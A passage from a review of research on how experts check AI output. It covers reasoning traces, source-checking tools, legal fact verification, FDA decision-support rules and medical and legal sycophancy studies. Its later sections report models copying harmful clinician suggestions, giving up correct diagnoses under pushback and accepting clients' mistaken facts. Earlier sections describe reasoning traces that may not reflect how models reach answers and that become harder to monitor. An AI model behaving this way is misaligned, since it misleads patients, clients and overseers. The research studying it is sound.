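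For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw only ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, as if they had met the candidate, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned $0.075 for every correct decision. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality rating and less accurate than people who had it.

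One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second saw a brief version of its reasoning, with one line of argument leading to the recommendation, and the third saw an extensive version with three.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
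| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People sensibly agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did. But those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it about four points more often than those who didn't, and benefited less from their own knowledge. The length of the reasoning didn't significantly affect agreement, so shortening it wouldn't solve the problem. Everyone had to decide alone first, so the effect can't come simply from people relying on the AI instead of thinking for themselves.

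The loss is modest, and the last row may exaggerate it because that row measures improvement from the first 20 candidates to the second 20. Chen, Gao and Liang report that seeing the reasoning slightly raised accuracy when both sides had the same information, because participants followed an AI that was usually better than they were. The groups that saw the reasoning therefore started from a higher level, which would shrink their later gain even if their final decisions were no worse. The four-point rise in agreement is stronger evidence because it compares the groups within the same phase.

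Physicians face a very similar situation, since a physician who has examined a patient may have noticed something that never made it into the notes, and the model has read only the notes. The experiment gave participants their extra knowledge as a number and told them that the AI didn't have it, two advantages the physician might lack. But an expert may have more confidence in her own knowledge than someone role-playing a hiring decision. Chen, Gao and Liang think that experts could be less susceptible for this reason, or more susceptible if the reasoning uses the authoritative vocabulary of their field, but they didn't test either possibility.

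Some evidence supports showing reasoning. Schröppel cites an experiment by Schelhorn and colleagues in which displaying a trace improved people's interaction with a data-analysis system. The first phase of the hiring experiment also shows a benefit, but people did better because they followed the model, which is not very encouraging for someone hoping to correct it. A person who knows more than the model needs a reason to use that knowledge, and a fluent argument for the model's conclusion doesn't provide one.

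An AI system can also examine the person's reasoning instead of presenting its own. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (February 2026) tests one such method, AI-Assisted Critical Thinking (AACT), on predicting house prices. The person gives her argument, and the system points out possible flaws by checking how changes to the argument would affect the conclusion. In the experiment, AACT reduced overreliance more than ordinary AI advice did, but took more mental effort. It was particularly helpful for some groups, including people very familiar with AI.

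That effort may limit how many people would use such a system. When Chang and colleagues showed their five professionals different kinds of guidance, four preferred direct recommendations and one preferred questions. None wanted to be challenged with provocations, which they found confrontational or vague. People may therefore prefer help that leaves their own reasoning unexamined. A physician could get some of the benefit without special software by writing down her diagnosis and her reasons for it, then asking the model what would have to be true for her to be wrong. Nobody in these experiments tested that, and the model's objections could also be mistaken.

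### Whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer

All these interfaces would be more useful if the trace were faithful, meaning that it reliably showed what produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness, because a model can give sound reasons for an answer it reached in some other way.

Suppose the lawyer in the deposit dispute mentions in her request that she represents the tenant. The model concludes that the landlord must return the deposit, and its trace covers only the statute and the repainting cases. She could test whether her remark influenced the conclusion by deleting the remark and rerunning the request several times, because answers vary. If the conclusion regularly changes, the remark mattered and the trace omitted it. She wouldn't find the omission by checking the trace, since every case in it might be real and relevant.

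*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study cited by Pang and colleagues, found that traces may not faithfully represent how models reach their answers. Records of a system's searches may have a similar limitation. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a system's search requests gave little sign of what its report would recommend.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues documented how much of the reasoning trace seven providers showed in March 2026, both in their chat products and in their programming interfaces for outside developers.

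| Provider and example model | In the chat product | Through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Summary | Summary |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Summary | Full trace |
| xAI, Grok 3 and 4 | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Qwen, Qwen3 and 3.5 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Mistral, Magistral | Full trace | Full trace |

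Summarising a model's reasoning can lose more information. If the reasoning shows uncertainty about a statute's date but the summary includes only that the model "identified the applicable law", the lawyer misses the clue that would have prompted her to check. The research interfaces can also lose information because they use a second model to reorganise the text. Hippo and ReTrace keep the original wording available, so users can check the reorganisation against it, but they can't check whether the original reflects how the model reached its answer.

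Links between a trace and an answer need the same caution. When a user points at a sentence in Hippo's answer, the system highlights the parts of the reasoning that seem related to it. GPT-4o picks those parts by comparing their meaning with the sentence's, and Pang and colleagues warn that the connection isn't causal. ReasonDiag's red arcs show which statements depend on each other in the argument. An error at the start of a long red path may not have affected the answer if something else had already determined it.

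The hiring experiment used summaries of this kind. Chen, Gao and Liang had Gemini's original reasoning rewritten in a streamlined form to imitate what commercial products show, so their participants responded to a tidied argument that ended in the recommendation. A raw trace, with its false starts and reversals, might persuade people less. Some ReTrace participants became doubtful when they saw hesitation in the model's reasoning. A raw trace would also take much longer to read.

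Developers also use traces to detect early signs that a model is misbehaving. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. The interface studies all used earlier models, and ReTrace and Hippo both depended on DeepSeek-R1, whose trace is unusually open. Their results may not apply to models whose reasoning is hidden or less informative.

An unfaithful trace can still be worth correcting, because an expert's edit can change the next answer, whatever produced the first one. The trace may also contain errors that she can check. If it gives a twelve-month count of falls that the trial report lists under three months, that is an error even if the model never used the number. But she can't conclude that an answer is sound because she found nothing wrong with the trace. She still has to check the answer's claims against the documents they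 came from.

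## Checking claims against their sources

Before relying on a cited claim, an expert has to confirm that the source exists, that it supports the claim, that it still holds and applies to her question, and that nothing decisive is missing. The table shows these four checks for the two invented examples.

| Check | Memo on the tenant's deposit | Review of walking programmes |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The cited decision appears in a law database. | The trial report appears in PubMed. |
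| It supports the claim | The court laid down this rule and didn't just mention it in passing. | The report gives this count of falls, at twelve months. |
| It still holds and applies | No later court has overruled the decision, and it binds courts in her state. | Nobody has retracted the report, and the participants were over 75 and lived at home. |
| Nothing decisive is missing | The memo covers contrary decisions and the lease's clause on repainting. | The review includes the trials that found no benefit. |

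A link from a claim to its source lets the expert quickly check whether the source exists. Clicking such links would have exposed the invented cases that some lawyers have cited in court filings. A link to the exact passage also helps the expert judge whether the source supports the claim, although she still has to read the passage and enough of the surrounding text to understand it.

The link is much less useful for checking whether a decision is still good law, because the text stays the same after a court overrules it. The lawyer needs a citator for that. The link is almost no help with omissions, since the memo has no links to decisions the model left out. To find those, she has to compare the memo with something beyond its citations, such as the full case file, another search or what she already knows.

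### Splitting papers and answers into claims

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, describe a system that tries to show omissions as well as sources. It answers researchers' questions about a set of scientific papers and compares each answer with the papers in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims. Each claim has to be a single checkable statement that makes sense on its own. The system then searches the paper for sentences that closely resemble the claim and stores them as possible evidence, along with the sentences around them.
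2. When the user asks a question, one model answers it from the papers. A second model splits the answer into claims and the evidence given for them.
3. The system selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question, and a model pairs them with answer claims that mean the same thing. The system also flags evidence in the answer that doesn't resemble the evidence selected from the papers.

The user can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim from a paper and its evidence. Teal cards show the relevant claims from papers that the answer included, and red cards show those it left out. A bar at the top shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

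The system measures resemblance by turning sentences into lists of numbers and comparing them to get a score of up to 1. It stores a sentence as possible evidence if the score is above 0.75, and flags evidence in an answer if the score is below 0.55. The team tried the second threshold on five examples and set it low so that users wouldn't get too many warnings. Resemblance is a rough test of support, because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "the landlord may keep the deposit" and "the landlord may not keep the deposit", can share nearly all their words.

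The red cards can show omissions only from the papers in the collection, and only if the model extracted the omitted claims. The team tested the extraction on 50 biomedical abstracts in which people had marked the sentences that made claims, and the model recovered 88% of those sentences. They don't report a similar test of the matching. A lawyer who loaded four decisions into such a system might learn that her memo had missed a point in one of them, but not that a fifth decision had overruled all four.

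### Less trust, but no more editing

Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA tested PaperTrail. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism from reviewers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. Clicking a highlighted sentence in the simpler interface opened the original passage, much as in commercial products.

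The team measured how far participants relied on the draft by how little they changed it:

$\text{Reliance} = 1 - \frac{LD(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$

$x$ is the original draft and $y$ is the edited one, both without common words such as "the". $LD$ is the smallest number of words to add, delete or replace to turn $x$ into $y$, and the denominator is the length of the longer text. A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing of substance.

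| | Source links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its text any more than with the simpler interface. They also found PaperTrail less usable, although they rated the workload about the same.

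It is hard to say whether the drop in trust was an improvement. The team didn't grade the edited drafts, so nobody knows whether participants removed errors or added missing facts. The reliance score doesn't distinguish corrections from changes in wording. If a draft has 150 words after the common ones are removed, correcting a single wrong number gives a score of 0.99, and so does replacing "large" with "big".

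With source links, participants who trusted the model more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57, where 0 means no relationship). With PaperTrail, the correlation was only 0.06, possibly because some participants left the text alone, expecting PaperTrail to warn them about any problems.

More than half the participants mentioned lack of time. The researchers had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One called it "excruciatingly slow". Another reported relying more on the AI and checking less because of the time limit.

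The cards also made checking harder. A participant with a small laptop found the screen cluttered and could read only a line or two at a time in some windows. Martin-Boyle and colleagues wanted people to be able to check claims in any order, but concluded that the rigid cards constrained how participants verified the text. Some participants wanted to read the papers first. One asked for more help finding where a claim appeared in a paper, because models often make mistakes by "stripping context".

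These results may make PaperTrail look easier to use than it was. The team excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because slow responses had kept them from engaging with the system. The participants also didn't know the papers well, which made omissions harder to spot.

Simple source links may still be worth having. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. PaperTrail's test compared detailed links with simpler ones, so it doesn't show how either compares with no links.

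### Listing the facts in a deposition

A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial. The transcript can run to hundreds of pages, and lawyers increasingly use language models to summarise it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that helps lawyers check these summaries against a list of "nuggets", which are sentences that each state one key fact and make sense on their own.

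A language model first extracts the nuggets from the transcript and records the page and line numbers that support each one. A model then compares the summary with this list and scores each nugget as fully present (2), partly present (1) or missing (0). For a partly present nugget, it also identifies the missing part.

The prototype checks whether each citation in the summary is accurate, covers the statement and is sufficient to support it. In one example, a summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines gave the amount but didn't mention life insurance. The prototype rated the citation as accurate and as covering the statement, but as insufficient to support it. A lawyer who clicked the link and saw "$10 million" might easily have accepted the citation.

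Lawyers can use the results to choose between two summaries or to improve one. To help them choose, the prototype shows the summaries side by side, highlighting shared facts in green and facts found in only one summary in blue or yellow. It also lists the facts missing from both. Two summaries may give the same facts in a different order and in different words, so clicking a fact shows where it appears in the other summary. Clicking a fact's citation opens the transcript at the cited lines.

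The lawyer revises the summary with the transcript on one side and the check results on the other. The prototype points out missing facts, weak citations and possible errors, but it doesn't change the text. If the landlord in the deposit dispute testified that he always repaints between tenancies and the summary left this out, the prototype could list it as missing, and the lawyer could add it with its page and line.

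Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines each. They used two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku to evaluate them. They don't report testing the prototype with lawyers or measuring how often its judgements are right. One of the researchers works at Nextpoint, a legal software company that supported the project with a gift.

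The main risk is that a model also writes the list. If it overlooks the landlord's remark about repainting, that fact will be missing from both the summary and the list of missing facts. A lawyer who sees that the summary covers everything on the list may then trust it more than she should. The researchers plan to let users add their own nuggets and mark some as vital. The marks would help with another weakness, that a witness's job title and a damaging admission can each count as one fact.

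### How lawyers verify facts

Both systems use documents that someone has already chosen, but lawyers spend much of their time finding out which documents to believe. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who work outside the courts, on matters such as company mergers, share offerings and contracts.

Fifteen of the lawyers said they begin with the client's aims and the law that applies, because these determine which facts matter. They then compare the client's contracts and financial records with official registers, court records and commercial databases. They interview executives and shareholders, and for large transactions they visit the site. When they find new information, they often return to an earlier step.

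The sources are often incomplete. Fourteen lawyers said that public information is scattered across many platforms. One said that some platforms don't update on time, so a missing record may not exist or may not have been published yet. Thirteen said that companies may present even their public information selectively. A shareholder might hide that he holds shares on someone else's behalf. An AI system could then accurately cite the official share register, with a working link, and still be wrong about who owns the company.

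Most of the lawyers already used AI, mainly to suggest search terms, explain unfamiliar industries, draft documents and flag possible risks in contracts. When it cited a regulation, they checked the official text, and this checking could take longer than doing the work without AI. One lawyer said that invented material was often logically structured and seemed well supported, so it was convincing until someone looked for the source.

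The lawyers were asked what they would want from a better system. One wanted any statement about shareholders to come with a dated screenshot of the official register and a link. Another wanted footnoted reports that connect each legal issue to the facts and the law. A third wanted a tool that recognises whether a provision is valid and excludes fictitious cases. One suggested labels such as "credibility 99%" to show where checking was most needed. These could save time, but only if someone had tested whether claims labelled 99% were right 99% of the time.

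Fourteen lawyers also worried about confidentiality. The documents that most need checking are often the most sensitive, and some clients forbid the use of AI. Lawyers who remove names and trade secrets before uploading a contract still have to check that the redaction worked.

Thirteen of the 18 lawyers interviewed had two years' experience or less, and they used Chinese company databases, so senior lawyers or those in other countries might have different priorities. The lawyers may also work differently under pressure than they described in the interviews.

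### The fear of missing something

For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 people who had worked in law for an average of 16.5 years, in roles that included company counsel, practising lawyer and law teacher. Fifteen said they often or very often skim long documents, but several feared that skimming would make them miss a hidden clause or a critical detail.

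The researchers showed participants an interface that keeps the whole text on the page but prints the less important words in grey, so a reader can skim the dark words and still read the rest. Fourteen participants compared this with an AI-written summary. Ten preferred the greyed text and four preferred the summary. One of the ten said of AI summaries, "I don't know what got left out." Another liked being able to check the context without returning to the original document.

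The greyed text also worried participants, because a model still decides which words matter. They pointed out that "must" and "may" create different obligations, and that "at least" can change the meaning of a clause. One said they wouldn't use it for a first reading, and another called it "totally useless" because lawyers have to read every word. One of the four who preferred summaries found it hard to ignore the grey words and tried to read everything.

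Participants also disagreed about when to use AI. Some read an AI summary first to get an overview, while others read the document themselves and then used AI to confirm their understanding. One identified problematic passages first, gave the model only those, and then compared the two sets of findings. Reading the document first takes longer, but it lets the lawyer compare the summary with their own understanding.

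Most participants based their opinions on a demonstration that used computing research papers, not legal documents. Their preferences therefore can't show whether the greyed text would help them catch more omissions than a summary would.

### What a checking interface needs

The interviews and the PaperTrail study suggest the following requirements. Each addresses a problem users reported, but none of these studies shows that meeting the requirement would help people catch more errors.

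| Requirement | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Open the exact passage, with the surrounding text | Lawyers in Han and colleagues' study trace cited rules back to the official text, and a PaperTrail user blamed errors on lost context. |
| Show where the source came from and when the system retrieved it | Lawyers told Han and colleagues that some registers update late. |
| Show whether a law is in force and how much authority a source has | A lawyer in Han and colleagues' study asked for validity checks, and one in Swoopes and colleagues' study wanted help telling stronger authorities from weaker ones. |
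| List relevant material that the answer left out, and say which documents the list covers | A participant in Swoopes and colleagues' study couldn't tell what AI summaries had omitted. |
| Distinguish quotation, paraphrase and inference | Invented material looked well supported to a lawyer in Han and colleagues' study. |
| Let people check in their own order and read the full source at any time | Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that the cards constrained verification. |
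| Respond quickly and show details only on request | PaperTrail users complained about delays and clutter. |
| Keep client documents under the lawyer's control | Fourteen of the 18 lawyers in Han and colleagues' study raised confidentiality. |

Some of these requirements conflict. A full list of omissions adds to the clutter, and extra checks by a model take time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing simple links for straightforward questions and the detailed comparison for complex or controversial ones. But the system would have to judge which questions are complex, and an error in the answer to a seemingly simple question could easily go unnoticed. In the deposit memo, for example, "Which statute applies?" looks straightforward to anyone who hasn't noticed the amendment.

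### Duties to check

The lawyers Han and colleagues interviewed hold themselves responsible for every fact in their work, including those supplied by an AI system. A lawyer has to be able to verify and defend each reference before signing. This duty covers all four checks, so a working link to a real case isn't enough.

US device law deals with the software that clinicians use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 amendment excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of that exclusion. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), published by a regulatory consultancy, the FDA issued this version on 29 January, replacing one from 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but the statute is. To fall outside the definition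 of a device, software has to meet four conditions:

- It isn't intended to analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It is intended to support a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or to make recommendations about them.
- It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

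The last condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, and doesn't require a physician to open the sources. Software that fails it isn't banned but counts as a device, which the FDA can regulate. One of the guidance's examples is software that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and lab results, for the clinician to review, revise and finalise.

Under its reading of the second condition, the FDA accepts clinical studies and guidelines as medical information, along with other material independently verified as accurate, reliable and "not omitting material information". A language model that draws on unchecked web pages might not meet that standard.

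According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain several things for independent review. These include the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This information could help a physician decide whether the software suits her patient. But it wouldn't explain why a language model recommended a particular drug today, and the model's reasoning trace may not reliably explain that either. She would need the trial or guideline behind the recommendation, and enough of its text to see whether it covers patients like hers.

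An expert also needs time to read the evidence. According to the National Law Review, the FDA added language in 2026 saying that it will consider how urgent a decision is and how far the software automates it when judging whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The PaperTrail study gives some support for considering time, since its participants could open the evidence for every matched claim, but many said they had been too rushed to use it properly.

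## What happens when the expert is wrong

Experts can mislead a model as well as correct it. A physician may overlook the right diagnosis, or a lawyer may pass on a client's mistaken account as fact, and the model receives these errors in the same form as good corrections.

### Visible agreement and hidden influence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic if the model gives up a correct medical position after the user pushes back. Polite disagreement and a softer tone don't count. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient believed in "Vorliera syndrome", which doesn't exist. Within one turn, the model put the syndrome at the top of its list of diagnoses, in place of the correct one.

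Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, study a less visible effect that they call content steering. It occurs when a model adopts a clinician's diagnoses or recommendations that it wouldn't have produced alone. Suppose a physician enters her list of possible diagnoses and asks the model for its own. If the model's list matches hers, it looks like a second opinion, but the model may have taken the items from her. She can't tell from the answer alone and would have to compare it with what the model produces without her list.

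### Sixty-one cases, with and without a clinician's opinion

Lopez and colleagues made that comparison with 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. Each model answered under three conditions:

- **Alone:** the model received only the patient's history, examination and test results.
- **After expert reasoning:** it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and suitable next steps.
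- **After misleading reasoning:** it received the same list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

One patient had pernicious anaemia, which results from a lack of vitamin B12. The expert version listed that diagnosis and a B12 test. The misleading version omitted both, and its suggestions included high-dose steroids and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

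The team tested eight models in 21 variants, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each variant answered every case 20 times under each condition. The team instructed the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, the share of answers containing at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the models had seen them. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

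The table shows how often six of the variants included the correct diagnosis anywhere in their lists.

| Model | Alone | After expert reasoning | After misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
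| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when given expert reasoning, and the gain was significant for all 21 variants. But the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model could improve just by copying it. GPT-4o probably copied a lot, since it was 22 points behind Gemini 3 Pro without the list but almost 4 points ahead with it.

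The models also became more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first, which copying wouldn't necessarily achieve. But a short list of plausible candidates makes the right one easier to pick, so the experiment can't distinguish better reasoning from copying.

The clinician's misleading reasoning lowered inclusion of the true diagnosis by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The drop was significant for 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-5's drop shrank from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4 when it reasoned more, but more reasoning made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. This was a fairly mild test, because the clinician left out the true diagnosis but didn't argue for a false one.

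The effect in a particular case can be much larger than the average. The team also gave GPT-4o 25 sets of notes by physicians who had missed the diagnosis in an earlier trial, *Tool to Teammate*. In three of the five cases, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis every time, with or without the notes. With the notes, its rate fell from 100% to 77.5% in another case and from 90.0% to 2.2% in the last.

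Some models may also have seen the published cases in training, which would make them harder to mislead. The paper reports that no model did significantly better on older cases, but its table marks a significant advantage for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On cases published before the end of its training data, misleading reasoning did not lower its accuracy (74.8% alone, 75.8% after). On later cases, its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. Its small average drop may therefore understate how easily a physician could mislead it about a new patient.

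### Repeating harmful advice

A clinician rated the potential harm of each misleading next step on a World Health Organization scale, and 246 steps had some potential for harm. A second clinician rated 114 of the steps and agreed with the first on 78.1%. Where they disagreed, the team used the more severe rating.

The table gives the share of harmful steps that a model repeated in at least one of its 20 answers.

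| Model | Mild (59 steps) | Moderate (99) | Severe (61) | Death (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |
| Average of all 21 variants | 58.4% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 32.1% |

Most models repeated the most dangerous suggestions less often than the mild ones, but GPT-4o repeated severe steps as often as mild ones.

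These figures include steps that a model would have recommended anyway. After seeing the clinician's list, GPT-4o's average answer contained 34.2 percentage points more of the harmful steps. For Gemini 3 Pro the increase was at most 0.51 points, so it would probably have recommended most of its harmful steps without the list. Hiding the list would protect a patient from the harmful steps GPT-4o copies from it, but would do little to reduce Gemini's errors.

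### Arguing about the diagnosis

Lopez and colleagues then tested disagreements between the clinician and the model. They took answers that listed the correct diagnosis and asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis from the list. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model chose wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it chose correctly. Each argument in the table included five reasons based on the case.

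The team defines corrigibility as the share of wrong choices that the model corrected, and resilience as the share of correct choices that it kept.

| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis when wrong (corrigibility) | Switched to the wrong diagnosis when right (100% minus resilience) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
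| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama switched to the clinician's diagnosis almost every time, so she could not tell from their agreement whether she was right. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the good corrections. Other researchers found similar resistance to correct feedback on mathematics and science questions.

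In 20 of the 21 variants, a plausible wrong diagnosis was more persuasive than one that the test results contradicted or that only a novice would consider. Even so, GPT-4o switched to the novice's diagnosis 78.5% of the time.

Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the clinician's wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when she gave reasons and 16.5% when she simply asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% and 73.9%. The researchers suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though they didn't test this. A physician who changes models therefore can't assume that the same way of phrasing a correction will work.

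### Filtering repeated answers

One way to limit the harm is to ask the model the same question many times and keep only what it recommends consistently:

1. The system sends the case and the clinician's notes to the model 20 times, in separate conversations.
2. It counts how many answers contain each recommended step.
3. It keeps the steps that appear in more than half of the answers and discards the rest.

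The table shows the average effect across all 21 variants. The helpful steps come from the expert version of the notes.

| Clinician's suggestion | Repeated in at least one answer | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate harm | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe harm | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |
| Helpful | 93.6% | 73.1% |

The filter removes many more harmful steps than helpful ones, but it still removes about a fifth of the helpful ones and requires generating 20 answers. It is also least effective on the models that most need filtering. GPT-4o repeated its clinician so consistently that 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps survived. For the Gemini models, the filter instead removed too much, keeping only 51.4–55.1% of the helpful steps.

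These reductions overstate the benefit to a physician who would otherwise read a single answer. If a harmful step appears in 4 of 20 answers, she has a 20% chance of seeing it, and the filter removes it. But if it appears in 12 of 20, the filter keeps it, and her chance of seeing it rises from 60% to 100%.

### Telling the model that the clinician is unsure

The team also changed the instructions for GPT-5 (without reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One version described the user as an inexperienced clinician who was likely to make mistakes. Another added a statement to the clinician's notes that began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case". A third combined the two.

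All three versions recovered the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 and Gemini had lost because of misleading reasoning, and Claude also improved. None of the versions noticeably reduced the benefit of expert reasoning. However, they did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini rank the correct diagnosis first.

The effect on harmful steps, averaged over the three models, depended on how serious the steps were.

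| Potential harm | In at least one of 20 answers: before | After | In more than half: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The new instructions worked least well on the most dangerous suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without the new instructions, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them, depending on the version.

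The statement of uncertainty also included an instruction not to let the clinician's reasoning affect the model's conclusions, so the improvement may come from that instruction rather than the admission of doubt. The difference matters because a physician who is wrong often doesn't feel unsure, and a system could add the instruction to every request without asking her. The team used these instructions only for the initial list of diagnoses, so the results don't show whether they would make a model less likely to accept a good argument later.

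Instructions helped less in a test with simulated patients. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three rounds of conversation, accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. Telling the models to look for bias, or to separate facts from opinions, recovered little of the lost accuracy.

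Zuo and colleagues got better results by giving the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, to make the diagnosis. Accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. Part of the gain may have come from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since it was designed for careful reasoning and some of the models it replaced were small.

### A client's mistaken account

Lawyers get many of their facts from clients, who may be wrong about both the facts and the law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how 26 models handle this, using 264 court cases from China and 197 from the United States. For each case, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believed them and another as the court found them. A simulated client answered the model's questions using the client's version. After up to ten turns, the model wrote a legal memo, and a panel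 of other models compared it with the court's version.

The scores below run from 0 to 1. "Facts handled correctly" means that the memo included a fact and, where necessary, corrected the client's view of it or noted that the evidence was weak.

| Model | Facts covered | Facts handled correctly | Legal issues resolved | Claims supported by the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.934 |
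| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.873 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.884 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.268 |

Zhang and colleagues treat a large gap between the first two scores as a sign of sycophancy, because the model has picked up the client's story without testing it. Grok had the largest gap of these six models. But a model can also mishandle a fact because it doesn't know the law, so the gap doesn't measure sycophancy alone. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, has the smallest gap only because it picked up so few facts.

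The paper sorts sycophantic errors into four levels.

| Level | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Treats the client's belief as established, invents supporting details or misorders events | It accepts the client's job title without checking the records. |
| Rules | Uses only favourable rules, chooses the wrong legal theory or confuses legal concepts | It treats a discretionary bonus as unpaid wages. |
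| Conversation | Asks questions that support the client's theory, or fills gaps in the client's favour | It turns short, evasive answers into a complete story. |
| Professional duty | Leaves out risks or raises unrealistic hopes | It suggests high damages without enough support. |

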